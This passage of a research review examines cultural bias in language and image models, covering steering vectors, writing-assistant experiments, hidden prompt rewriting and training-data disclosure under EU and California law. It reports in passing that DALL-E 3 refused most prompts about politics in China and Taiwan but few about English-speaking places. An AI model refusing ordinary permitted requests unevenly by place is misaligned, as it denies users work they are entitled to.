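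These increases are small, and they concern variety in what a model writes, not whether it leaves out the customs of a particular region or minority. Fine-tuning on national averages could have a similar effect, but this experiment doesn't test that. The BBQ results are slightly reassuring. The test includes questions like the one about the rude guest, and tuning on cultural examples left Tiny Aya Global's overall score unchanged, while its score on the nationality questions rose from 68.3 to 69.5. But BBQ tests for prejudice against particular groups, and a model could pass it while assuming that all Koreans want the same wedding.

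### Missing or merely unused

Elicitation can help only if a model has the knowledge but doesn't use it. Veselovsky and colleagues illustrate this with pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but green when asked about pumpkins in Japan.

In one test, seven models answered questions with two options, one American and one local. Their scores usually differed by more than 10 percentage points between prompts in English that said where the user lived and prompts where the only clue was the language of the question. The gap was 35 points for Gemma 2 9B and 22 for the larger Gemma 2 27B, and it reached 68 for one small model in Bengali. Adding a single local word to the prompt, such as the name of a dish or a currency, closed most of the gap.

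Some failures to give a local answer were not mistakes. When no country was stated, GPT-4o declined 64 per cent of the questions about cities and 32 per cent of those about names. A question about a common name "here" cannot be answered unless the location is given, so refusing it, or asking for the location, is arguably the competent response. The two-option format, however, may overstate the models' local knowledge, because a model can choose the local name just by avoiding the American one.

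Other tests suggest that a lot of knowledge really is missing. BLEnD's original questions name the place, so confusion about which culture the user meant can't explain a wrong answer. In Sahu and colleagues' tests, Tiny Aya Global still got only 31 per cent of the questions about Ethiopia right in English and 12 per cent in Amharic. Some of that difference may come from how the test marks short answers in Amharic, but the model had probably learned some facts that it couldn't produce in that language. It also failed on more than two thirds of the questions in each language, and telling it that the user is Ethiopian is unlikely to fix those errors.

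A developer can therefore start by asking the model directly, naming the country and using more than one language. If the answers are right, elicitation may be enough. If they are wrong however the developer words the question, the model probably needs new information from training or a web search. Web search helped some models a little in the tests described earlier.

### How a steering vector works

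Steering can bring out knowledge that a model has but doesn't use, even when the prompt doesn't name the country. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers. In steering, researchers change these numbers while the model is writing, without retraining it.

To build a steering vector, Veselovsky and colleagues gave the model the same questions with and without a sentence naming the country. At a chosen layer, they averaged the numbers for each set of prompts and subtracted one average from the other:

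v = average of h with the country − average of h without it

Here h is the list of numbers for the last token of the prompt. When a user later asks a question without naming a country, the researchers add the difference to the model's numbers at that layer:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. In an invented example with two numbers instead of thousands, the averages are (0.8, 0.1) when the prompt mentions the country and (0.3, 0.2) when it doesn't, so the vector is the difference, (0.5, −0.1). With α set to 2, adding twice the vector changes a state of (0.4, 0.3) to (1.4, 0.1), and the model continues as if the prompt had mentioned the country.

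The researchers chose which layers to steer by copying the model's activations from a prompt with cultural context into one without it, one layer at a time, and checking which layers changed the answer. In Gemma 2 9B, copying layers from about the 23rd to the 30th made the local answer more likely. The table shows the percentage of cases in which steering at such layers produced the local answer, using one vector for each country.

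| Country | Local language only | With steering | Country named in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62.1 | 77.7 | 88.3 |
| France | 59.7 | 67.2 | 89.5 |
| Russia | 55.1 | 74.4 | 85.8 |
| Türkiye | 56.0 | 70.1 | 91.3 |

Steering closed between a quarter and two thirds of the gap, so it was less accurate than naming the country in the prompt. But the steered stories were more varied, and the judging model rated them less stereotypical and more faithful to the culture.

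Veselovsky and colleagues also tested the model on Türkiye using an average of the other countries' vectors, which drew on no prompts about Türkiye. The model still gave the local answer 67.8 per cent of the time, nearly as often as with the Turkish vector. Much of the effect must therefore be a general push towards the place where people speak the prompt's language, and the Turkish facts must already have been in the model. The vector also helped when the options came from several different cultures, which suggests that it does more than steer the model away from American answers.

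### Steering with recognisable features

In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) built vectors from parts that people can inspect. They used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that translate a model's internal numbers into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to a recognisable idea. One responded to olives and olive oil, and was active for Greece, Italy, Spain and Türkiye.

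The researchers gave the models 4,334 statements about 22 countries and selected the features that best distinguished the countries. For each country, they averaged these features over its statements and subtracted the average for the other countries. They then converted the difference back into the form of the model's internal activations and added it to them as the model wrote.

Two language models judged the resulting stories and other creative writing against text from the prompt "I am from" followed by the country. For Gemma 2 9B, they rated the text steered without the country's name as more faithful to the culture in 48 per cent of comparisons, and the prompted text in 24 per cent. For rare cultural details, the figures were 53 and 17 per cent. Using both methods together did better still. Khanuja and colleagues conclude that models often contain knowledge of less common customs that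 prompts fail to bring out, although this varies by culture.

The comparison favours steering in one respect, because for each country the researchers chose the weakest setting at which the steered text scored higher on culture than the text from the country prompt. No people from the 22 countries judged the writing. A language model may also give a higher score to a text that includes many conspicuous details, much as names alone made stories look French in the experiment by Feng and colleagues.

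The results also differed between countries. Out of 25 comparisons on faithfulness for each country, steering won 19 and lost 3 for Thailand, but won 5 and lost 11 for Egypt. When the prompt also named Egypt, steering won 13 and lost 5. The vector seems to have contained useful information about Egypt, but not enough to identify the country, and the researchers don't know why.

### What steering cannot recover

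Han and colleagues used steering to test whether the training that lowered BLEnD scores had destroyed knowledge or only suppressed it. At least some of the knowledge had survived. For the model with the mildest form of that training, a vector pointing towards local answers raised the BLEnD score from 46.9 to 48.1 and lowered the general exam score by 0.1. Applying the vector at a deeper layer helped with local questions without lowering the exam score.

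The two models with the strongest training responded less to steering, and the researchers conclude that some cultural detail is permanently lost. That is possible, but one vector's failure is weak evidence for it, because another vector or a plain question might still bring out the answer. Naming the country in the same questions would test this more directly.

A steering vector also reflects the assumptions in the examples used to build it. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) describes vectors built from sentences in different languages. Regions that share a language got the same vector, so the method could not reflect differences between them. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) suggests that a single fixed vector for each country fits poorly when the target has six separate attributes, though a better search for vectors might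 help. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids naming countries and builds each vector from two answers to the same dilemma, one for each end of a scale of values. That keeps national clichés out of the examples, but someone still has to decide where to place a country on the scale and whether one position can represent everyone in it.

Khanuja and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their country vectors. Their method would work with regions or communities if somebody collected statements about each. But as tested, none of the remedies in the table below deals with disagreement inside a country. A dash means the studies include no relevant measurement.

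| Remedy | Missing facts | Unused knowledge | Stereotypes and sameness | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the country in the prompt | Adds none | Brings out much of it | Increases both | — |
| Web search | Small gains for two of three models | — | — | — |
| Steering vector | Adds none | Brings out some of it | Less of both than naming the country | General exam score down 0.1 in one test |
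| Tuning on selected cultural examples | No gain on BLEnD | Small gains on NormAd | No change on BBQ | Mathematics down 5.0 |
| Training with cultural labels | No gain on BLEnD | NormAd up 8.0 for immediate answers | BBQ up 6.0 | NormAd down 3.9 after step-by-step reasoning |
| Tuning on survey answers and stories | — | Possible gain for one of three models | Cultures slightly more distinct | — |
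| Tuning on native speakers' ratings (CARE) | Small gains on BLEnD and INCLUDE | Probably brings out some of it | — | One model down 6.1 on an Arabic test |

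## Cultural effects on people who use the systems

A biased answer on a test does no harm by itself. People use these models through products such as writing assistants, health chatbots and image generators, and someone who knows their own culture can ignore a bad suggestion. Researchers have to watch people using the products to find out whether they do ignore bad suggestions.

### Writing with an American-leaning assistant

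*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment with 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had each lived in one country all their lives. Each participant wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to see suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever they paused. They did not tell GPT-4o to be American, but the first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

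With suggestions, the average time per text fell from 278 to 180 seconds for Indians (35 per cent) and from 232 to 161 seconds for Americans (30 per cent). The difference between the two reductions could easily be due to chance.

The paper nevertheless concludes that Americans gained more. This conclusion rests on another measure, words written per second divided by the number of suggestions accepted. Indians accepted 25 per cent of suggestions and Americans 19 per cent, which automatically lowers the Indians' score. A writer who accepted four suggestions would get half the score of an equally fast writer who accepted two, even if both had saved the same time. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Americans saved more time.

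Agarwal and colleagues also report that Indians changed a suggestion in 63.5 per cent of their texts, compared with 59.4 per cent for Americans. They tested this gap on 100 random resamplings of the same texts and treated each resampling as new evidence, which it is not. The results varied so much between resamplings that a gap of 4 points is weak evidence of a real difference between the groups.

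The evidence that the writing itself changed is better. The researchers used an OpenAI program to turn each text into a list of numbers, then compared the lists to score how similar the texts were. The average similarity score between Indian and American texts on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them.

To find out how much each group had moved towards the other, the researchers also compared texts written with suggestions in one country to texts written without them in the other. Suggestions brought Indians' writing closer to unassisted American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans' writing closer to unassisted Indian writing by 0.12. Both effects are small, and the researchers did not test whether one was reliably larger. Texts from the same country also became more alike, by a similar amount in both groups. The simplest explanation is that the suggestions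 moved everyone's writing towards GPT-4o's own style, which was closer to the way Americans already wrote.

A second test gives a better measure of the loss. A simple program correctly identified the writer's country for 90.6 per cent of the texts written without suggestions and 83.5 per cent of those written with them. For the emails, which didn't include a favourite dish or festival that could reveal the writer's country, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent. Labelling every assisted email "Indian" would have been correct 55 per cent of the time.

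The content changed too. Without suggestions, one Indian participant described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting the house with earthen lamps. Another, with suggestions, wrote about sweets, gifts and "happiness and warmth". No Indian participant chose sushi as a favourite food without suggestions, but three did with them. The share who picked an Indian public figure was 54 per cent without suggestions and 44 per cent with them, but the groups were small, so this difference is weak evidence that preferences changed.

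Liu and Shu (2026) show in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* that similarity scores of this kind can be misleading, because some programs rate texts as more alike merely for being longer. In their review of 31 studies, the risk was greatest for programs never trained to judge similarity and for comparisons over time. This experiment made a one-off comparison using a commercial service, and they rated no comparisons of that type as at risk. The Indian and American texts were also similar in length in all four groups, so length is unlikely to explain the result.

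### Newer models and other kinds of writing

In *Fluent but Foreign*, the study of Indian models described earlier, Agarwal and colleagues ran a similar writing experiment with Indian participants and Sarvam-M, a 2025 model built in India. Sarvam-M preserved Indian writing styles no better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Its first suggestions for foods and public figures were non-Indian 92 per cent of the time. When one participant chose Indian Independence Day as a favourite festival, Sarvam-M suggested celebrating with a barbecue, as Americans do on their Independence Day.

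*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat with 2026 models, though it tests whole emails instead of short suggestions. In the study, 86 Japanese and 89 American employees each wrote three emails to a supervisor in their own language. They wrote the first alone, and for the other two they could start from a draft, one direct and one deferential, which the researchers had chosen from the output of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The direct draft of a request for leave to attend a friend's wedding includes the statement that missing it is "truly not an option for me", while the deferential one includes an apology for "this selfish request".

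The researchers counted apologies, polite request forms and other signs of deference per 100 words. Japanese participants used more of them when writing alone. The table shows how much the count changed with each draft.

| Writers | Direct draft | Deferential draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.7 | +0.2 |
| American | −0.5 | +4.9 |

A draft in the less familiar style changed both groups' emails far more, and Sakai and colleagues conclude that mismatched drafts are more disruptive. But people edited little. On average, at least 87 per cent of the words in the final emails came from the draft, so a draft further from someone's usual style was almost bound to produce a larger change. It is more informative that Japanese employees kept so much of a draft that was blunt by their standards, though they edited it slightly more than the deferential one, which supplied 90 per cent of the words.

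The experiment probably exaggerates what happens in offices. The researchers picked the pairs of drafts with the greatest contrast and left out people who did not ask for both drafts (36 per cent of the Americans and 3 per cent of the Japanese). All three models also wrote more deferentially when prompted in Japanese, so a Japanese user would often get a more suitable draft than the direct one in the study. The researchers did not measure how a supervisor would have reacted.

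Some evidence comes from published papers rather than experiments. *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues, 2025) analysed the titles and abstracts of 5.65 million papers from 2021 to 2024 with at least one author in a non-English-speaking country. It classed a paper as AI-assisted if it contained words that had spread rapidly since ChatGPT appeared. After 2022, these papers moved closer to American scientific English than the others did, especially when all the authors worked in a country whose language is very different from English.

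That study compares abstracts over time and uses a program not trained to judge similarity. Liu and Shu warn about both practices, so changes in the length of abstracts may account for some of the trend. If the trend is real, a chemist who has trouble getting published because of imperfect English may welcome sounding American, but someone writing about Diwali has less to gain from it. Filimonovic and colleagues leave open whether the change is genuine inclusion or a growing dependence on one standard.

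### Where users want cultural awareness

Sahu and colleagues surveyed 81 people about the tasks for which AI most needs better cultural awareness. Creative writing, translation, and emails and messages ranked highest. The Indian, American and Japanese participants in the experiments did tasks similar to creative writing and to writing emails and messages.

The researchers add that these tasks also have the most cultural content in training data. Their counts support this for translation and for messages, where 33 per cent of the items were cultural, but not for creative writing, where the share was 17 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for looking up local information. Respondents' answers were spread more evenly over the tasks than the cultural content was. Only 3 per cent of medical questions in the data were cultural, and the researchers think that even medical and technical help would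 benefit from more cultural content.

The sample is too small and too selective to represent users in general. The researchers distributed an online form through social media, a method that tends to attract people who already care about the subject. Of the 76 respondents who said where they lived, 44 were in Canada or the United States, four in Africa and two in South America. Some of the North American respondents may have grown up elsewhere, but the published table gives only residence. The survey is useful for identifying tasks to study, but it provides little evidence of how often users run into cultural problems.

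### Hidden rewriting in image systems

In many commercial image generators, a language model rewrites the user's request and adds detail before the image model receives it. Someone who types "a lawyer in Finland" may wrongly assume that the image model receives those words. Users usually can't turn off the rewriting, and the ordinary web versions don't show them the new text.

Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) audited this step in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, using a benchmark called WORLDVIEW. They wrote 280 prompts about everyday subjects such as housing, work and politics. They submitted each one once in English with no place named, and then in 31 combinations of local language and named place, for a total of 8,960 prompts in 15 languages. They collected the rewritten prompts from OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Google's Imagen 4 in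 March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026.

The rewriting often added national symbols unrelated to the request. DALL-E 3 added the Sydney Opera House and a koala for an Australian opposition politician, and pyramids behind an Egyptian out running. GPT-Image added snow-dusted buildings and a flag motif for the Finnish lawyer. Across the three systems, sombreros and mariachi tended to appear for Mexico, and deserts and palms for Saudi Arabia.

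Urman and colleagues first measured how far the rewritten text for each place differed in meaning from the default, the version with no place named. On a scale where 0 means no difference, text for the United States was closest to the default in all three systems, at 0.21 to 0.31, followed by text for Britain. The difference reached 0.47 for Finnish-language prompts about Finland. Some difference is appropriate, since a living room in Cairo should not look like one in Ohio. Language may also explain some of the gap, because the prompts for the default, the United States and Britain were all in English.

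Their second measure, which they call flattening, comes closer to stereotyping. It averages two shares:

F = (P + S) / 2

P is the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive to the place. S is the share of prompts to which the system added at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. For the Swiss and Nordic prompts with the highest scores, P was 15 to 22 per cent, but S was 77 to 96 per cent. A few words such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet" therefore appeared almost regardless of the subject.

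The problem also affects Switzerland and Finland, which are rich European countries, so it isn't simply Western systems caricaturing everyone else. Some Arabic-speaking places differed greatly from the default but had only moderate flattening scores. The systems seem to have added more varied details for these places, or at least repeated the same few less often.

### Why testing the model can miss the fault

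The audit shows stereotypes in the rewritten prompts. To test whether image models would have drawn the same things without the rewriting, the researchers gave original and rewritten prompts about the United States, Britain, Australia and India to two image models that have no rewriting step, then had another model describe the pictures. With the rewritten prompts, the average flattening score rose from 0.75 to 0.86 for one image model and from 0.85 to 0.98 for the other. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of Australia only with the rewritten prompts, as did pubs and cobblestones for Britain.

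India was a partial exception. The image models drew bindis and dhotis when given the original prompts, and the rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal, so both parts of a system can contribute stereotypes. In the three commercial systems, 33 to 46 per cent of the features that distinguished a place's pictures were already distinctive in the rewritten text.

The image model receives a rewritten version of the user's request, so someone who tests it directly with the original request may never see the koala. Searching the image model's training pictures won't explain the koala either, because the model correctly drew one when the rewritten request included one. The koala may come from the rewriting model's training or from instructions that a developer gave it. Testing only the finished product reveals the koala but not which part added it, so an auditor needs to see the rewritten request.

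The rewritten prompt is not always available. Urman and colleagues had planned to include xAI's system, but around March 2026 it began returning an empty field in place of the rewritten prompt. Their causal test also covers only one rewriting model, GPT-5.4 nano, which they chose partly because it was cheap. A more capable model might add fewer clichés. The test covers only four English-speaking settings, plus a smaller check on Switzerland.

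Safety filters can also treat places differently. DALL-E 3 refused 72 per cent of the prompts about politics in China and 66 per cent of those about politics in Taiwan, but fewer than 17 per cent of those for English-speaking places. Writing assistants also have instructions that users don't see. In the experiment with Indian and American writers, one such instruction, which was fixed, set the kind of suggestion GPT-4o made. Adding "I live in India" to a prompt often improves a chatbot's answers, but these writers could not add it.

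### The missing field trials

The writing experiments measure changes in text, which may not matter to the writer. In health, counselling or education, researchers could measure more important outcomes, such as whether patients keep taking a medicine. A field trial would randomly assign people to a culturally adapted system or an otherwise identical one and compare the results. No such trial has been found in these three fields, though medical and education journals may contain some.

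Several projects have built or planned culturally adapted health chatbots. *Designing Around Stigma* (2026) presents one for menstrual health education in Pakistan. *An Ubuntu-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Cognitive Behavioral Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) describes another for therapy in South Africa that uses local metaphors and everyday physical descriptions instead of terms like "anxiety". According to the South African paper, cultural familiarity makes people more comfortable and more likely to keep using the tool. This is plausible, but neither project appears to have tested its chatbot against an unadapted version.

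Deciding what to vary in a trial would also be hard. The South African design includes simpler wording and optional translation into local languages, which could help patients regardless of the cultural content, so a trial would need a third version with those changes but without the local metaphors and norms. Peters, Espinoza and Da Re (2025), in *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world*, consulted citizens and professionals in Latin America and found that culture was entangled with economics, politics, geography and local logistics. For example, a chatbot that got every custom right could still fail a patient by recommending a clinic a day's journey away.

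## What developers disclose about their training data

Urman and colleagues could show that image systems were adding koalas and sombreros to prompts, because the systems returned the rewritten versions. Training data are harder to inspect because few developers release them. Outsiders mostly rely on documents that developers publish voluntarily or because a law requires it.

### Documentation formats

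Researchers designed formats for describing data well before any law required one. The most detailed on culture is the data statement, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018 for language datasets. A data statement must specify the variety of a language, such as Lebanese Arabic rather than just Arabic, and describe the people who produced the text and those who labelled it, including their age, gender, ethnicity, native language and social class.

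In the same year, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets of any kind. A datasheet covers who collected the data, what they were paid, which groups appear and whether a sample is representative, for instance geographically. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues' model cards instead describe a finished model, including its intended uses and its test results for different cultural and demographic groups. Data cards, which Google researchers introduced in 2022, summarise a dataset's sources, how people collected and labelled it, and the decisions that could affect a model's performance.

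These formats suit datasets that a small team put together. The makers of CARE could describe the nine native speakers who did most of the rating, but nobody could describe all the people who wrote billions of web pages. Many developers also skip documentation. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, cite a study of Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, in which only 44.2 per cent of the models had a model card.

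Zaghouani (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse*, argues that labels such as "multilingual" mean little unless developers specify which languages, dialects and genres the data includes. He gives the example of *demokaraasi*, a Wolof word that people in Senegal associate more with solidarity and collective security than with choosing between candidates. A reader who knows only that a dataset is multilingual can't tell whether it includes any Wolof.

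### The European Union's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. Providers must use a template that the European Commission published in July 2025.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Enforcement began on schedule on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its global turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

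The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) has a field for the "linguistic characteristics" of the data and another for "other relevant characteristics", but no separate field for countries, regions or cultures. Providers must also list large public datasets, summarise the most relevant websites they crawled, and describe any licensed data, user data and synthetic (AI-generated) data. The document presents these requirements as a "common minimal baseline".

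Open Future, an advocacy group that had drafted its own template, wanted much more detail. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, the group welcomes the fact that the summary covers every stage from pretraining to post-training, and that the Commission recognises anti-discrimination as one of the interests at stake. But it objects that the Commission accepts broad ranges instead of exact sizes. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so the largest dataset in it could be 10,000 times the size of the smallest. Even exact totals would reveal little about culture unless developers broke them down by language or place.

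### One closed model and one open one

Two summaries follow the same template but differ in how much they disclose. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers a model whose data and parameters are not public. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Apertus 1.5, a family of models with open data and open weights.

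| Information | GPT-6 Astra | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | 17 trillion tokens |
| Languages | "Strong English coverage" and "substantial representation" of others | Over 1,000, in proportion to their presence on the web |
| Share of each language | Not given | Not given |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | 18 named datasets, with a link to a full list |
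| Websites crawled | Types of site only | Not given |
| Countries or cultures covered | Not given | Not given |
| Synthetic data | From three named models and others without names | Used, but not described |
| People who wrote examples | Staff, vendors and "experienced professionals" | None reported |

OpenAI says in its summary that English is prominent but does not give its share of the text. It presents broad geographic coverage as a goal rather than a measured result, writing that the collection "aims to provide" it. The websites include "region-specific portals", but OpenAI does not name the regions.

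The entry on synthetic data is more informative. OpenAI used AI models to add examples where specialised data were scarce, including in some languages. Part of what GPT-6 Astra learned in less common languages may therefore come from other models rather than from people who speak those languages. Such text could improve the model's grammar without adding anything about local customs. OpenAI doesn't list the languages, so speakers can't tell whether theirs is included.

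The Apertus summary has no figures for countries or individual languages either. Its only mention of culture is in the description of a Chinese image dataset. But it names the datasets, so readers can examine them or look for existing studies of them. Much of the text comes from FineWeb-2, which Al Ghussin and colleagues audited. The Apertus team filtered it further, so the models were probably trained on even fewer than the few hundred Chichewa documents from Malawi that the audit found.

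The best figure for English, about 60 per cent of the web data, comes from a presentation about Apertus by the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS, 2026) rather than from the official summary. The same slides contain a rare measurement of how a data policy affects the mix of languages. Removing websites whose owners had opted out of AI training cut the English data by 8 per cent and the rest by 4 per cent. If the 60 per cent figure describes the data left after the removals, English would have made up about 61 per cent without them. The opt-outs therefore hardly changed the balance between English and other languages, though they could still have removed important sources in a particular country.

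Developers can volunteer more than the template requires. Blankvoort and colleagues note that the makers of the Polish model Bielik used an optional field to report using Polish and EU legal and administrative material, as well as Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, which are spoken in parts of Poland. But Bielik is a fine-tuned version of a model from the French company Mistral. The Indian models discussed earlier often kept the outlook of the foreign models they were built on, so a reader who wants to trace Bielik's cultural influences would also need to know about Mistral's data.

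### How much developers have published

When Blankvoort and colleagues searched in January 2026, they found only four documents clearly labelled as public summaries, and none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Most of the large companies have since published some. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website run by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, lists 80 summaries as of early December. It also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but don't have one, though this part of the analysis is preliminary. One of them is Tiny Aya Base, the Cohere model that Sahu and colleagues used to test whether cultural labels improve training.

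The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. Small open projects, such as those of the French company Pleias, get the best grades. GPT-6 Astra's summary gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. No summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta gets higher than a C+ on either measure.

These grades measure how well a developer has completed the template, not how much a reader can learn about culture. In August, for example, the AI Accountability Lab gave Apertus 1.5 a C for transparency, mainly because its developers had reported using crawlers without describing them (*Apertus v1.5*, 2026). A reader interested in culture would have learned far more from the list of datasets than from the name of a crawler. The grade has since risen to B+.

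Developers' failure to name the websites they crawled matters more for culture. None had done so when enforcement began, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Most also used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without stating which of its periodic releases. Even a partial list of websites would let outsiders roughly map a model's sources, as Al Ghussin and colleagues did for FineWeb.

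The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores large developers on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was about 40 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 the year before, though the fall partly reflects changes to some indicators and the newly added companies. Training data was one of the areas where companies disclosed least. IBM scored 95 overall, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

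Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, an entry in that edition, shows what disclosure looked like before EU enforcement began. Anthropic listed public web pages, labelling services and paid contractors, users who had agreed to share their data, and data it had generated itself. These categories describe how Anthropic obtained its data, but not whether it was collected in one country or many.

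### California's law

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required similar summaries for generative AI systems released to the public since January 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics that developers must cover. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and kinds of data points, copyright, personal information, collection dates and the use of synthetic data. They do not include language, region or the background of the people who wrote or rated the data.

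The law also applies to anyone who substantially modifies a system, including by fine-tuning it. A company that adapted a model for Spanish-speaking patients in Los Angeles would therefore have to publish a summary if the change materially affected the model's performance. The company could comply without naming the countries its Spanish text came from.

The law sets no penalties of its own, but California could enforce it through the state's unfair competition law. xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that it compels the company to speak, is too vague and takes its trade secrets without compensation. California replies that the summaries are factual product information and help people assess where a system's biases or limitations might come from. That last argument also applies to culture, although the law doesn't require the summaries to address it.

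A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. An appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by the end of the month. The duty to publish remains in force, but the courts have not decided whether the law is constitutional.

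With two laws, readers can also compare a company's answers. In California, OpenAI reported that it began collecting data around 2018. In its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra, it said the crawled data goes back to about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. The oldest pages may come from someone else's archive, which could explain the difference, but OpenAI doesn't name such an archive.

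Neither law was written mainly with culture in mind, and a law is unlikely to produce cultural information that it doesn't require. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that calls for openness stem chiefly from concerns about data quality, privacy and copyright. They argue that the resulting policies often miss their aims because lawmakers have used too little of the research on effective disclosure.

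### Rules for how models should behave

Developers have been more open about how they want their models to treat people with different values. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to act in ways that people from many traditions, religions and worldviews could reasonably accept. It also wants Claude to help people on their own terms and be wary of reducing the world's diversity. On contested political questions, Claude should normally give balanced information and not volunteer its own opinion.

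In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI says its models should by default take an objective point of view that stays the same across languages. For topics outside the American context, they should draw on the relevant local context and present the main views held there. This separate instruction suggests that OpenAI treats the American context as the starting point.

Answers should be consistent across languages for universal facts but not for local ones, and the tests described earlier show that models often fail to distinguish the two.

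Both documents describe the developer's aims, but neither says where the cultural content of the training data comes from or how closely a model's default answers match public opinion in different countries. A user in Jordan could read every rule about balance without learning that earlier models' answers about religion were far from those of most Jordanians.

### Obstacles to fuller disclosure

Some developers keep their sources secret because they believe their choice of data gives them an advantage. In its complaint, xAI called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. It later argued that even a partial account could show rivals which data to collect. This is a reasonable objection to publishing a list of suppliers, but a much weaker one to publishing the share of text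 in each language or from each country, since a rival who learned that 0.2 per cent of the pages came from Kenya would not know which pages to copy.

Copyright is another reason developers are vague. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments. The AI Accountability Lab found that no summary mentioned any of the data sources involved in current lawsuits over AI training. Naming websites would help readers work out which cultures a model's training data came from, but it would also help copyright holders find out whether a developer had used their work, which is partly why the EU created the summary. Developers who fear lawsuits could still publish totals by country, though these would be less useful to copyright holders and harder for outsiders to check.

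Even a developer that wants to be open can find it difficult to trace the origins of synthetic data. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate data for GPT-6 Astra. To trace the cultural content of that data, a reader would need to know what those models were trained on. The AI Accountability Lab could find a training data summary for only one of three GPT-5.6 models, and that summary received a D+ for usefulness. OpenAI also used models from other companies but did not name them. Each generation of synthetic data adds another set of models to trace, and a developer may have no access to the records of the other companies that built them.

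The people who write and rate examples should be easier to document, because they are paid for the work. A developer could ask its vendors how many workers they have in each country and which languages those workers speak, then publish the figures without names. OpenAI's summary mentions vendors and experienced professionals but not where these workers live. The template has no dedicated section for this information, although data statements have had one since 2018. Counts by country would not show how much influence each group had, since a few people may write the instructions that thousands follow.

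There is also no agreed way to measure cultural content, as the very different counts for the Aya Dataset showed. A developer could raise its published figure by adopting a broader definition. A useful summary would therefore have to include the definition and the labelling method, and two developers' figures would be comparable only if they used the same ones.

### What a cultural data summary could contain

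A short supplement to the European template could cover most of this. The figures below are for an invented model.

| Entry | Example | Could a developer fill it in today? |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | English 55%, Spanish 5%, Swahili 0.03% | Yes, with some errors |
| Where web pages come from | Region known for 26% of pages; of these, United States 30%, Nigeria 0.2% | Partly |
| Places the text describes | In a labelled sample, India 8%, Angola 0.02% | As an estimate |
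| Cultural share at each stage | Pretraining 60%, fine-tuning 14%, with the definition attached | As an estimate |
| Effect of filters | Removed 40% of pages from Kenya and 28% from Britain | Partly |
| Paid writers and raters | 1,200 people: Kenya 45%, Philippines 30%, United States 25% | Yes, if vendors keep records |
| Synthetic data | 12% of tokens, from three named models | Yes |
| Cultural origin of the synthetic data | **Unknown** | No |
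| Who wrote the web text | **Unknown** | No |
| Range of views within each country | **Unknown** | No |

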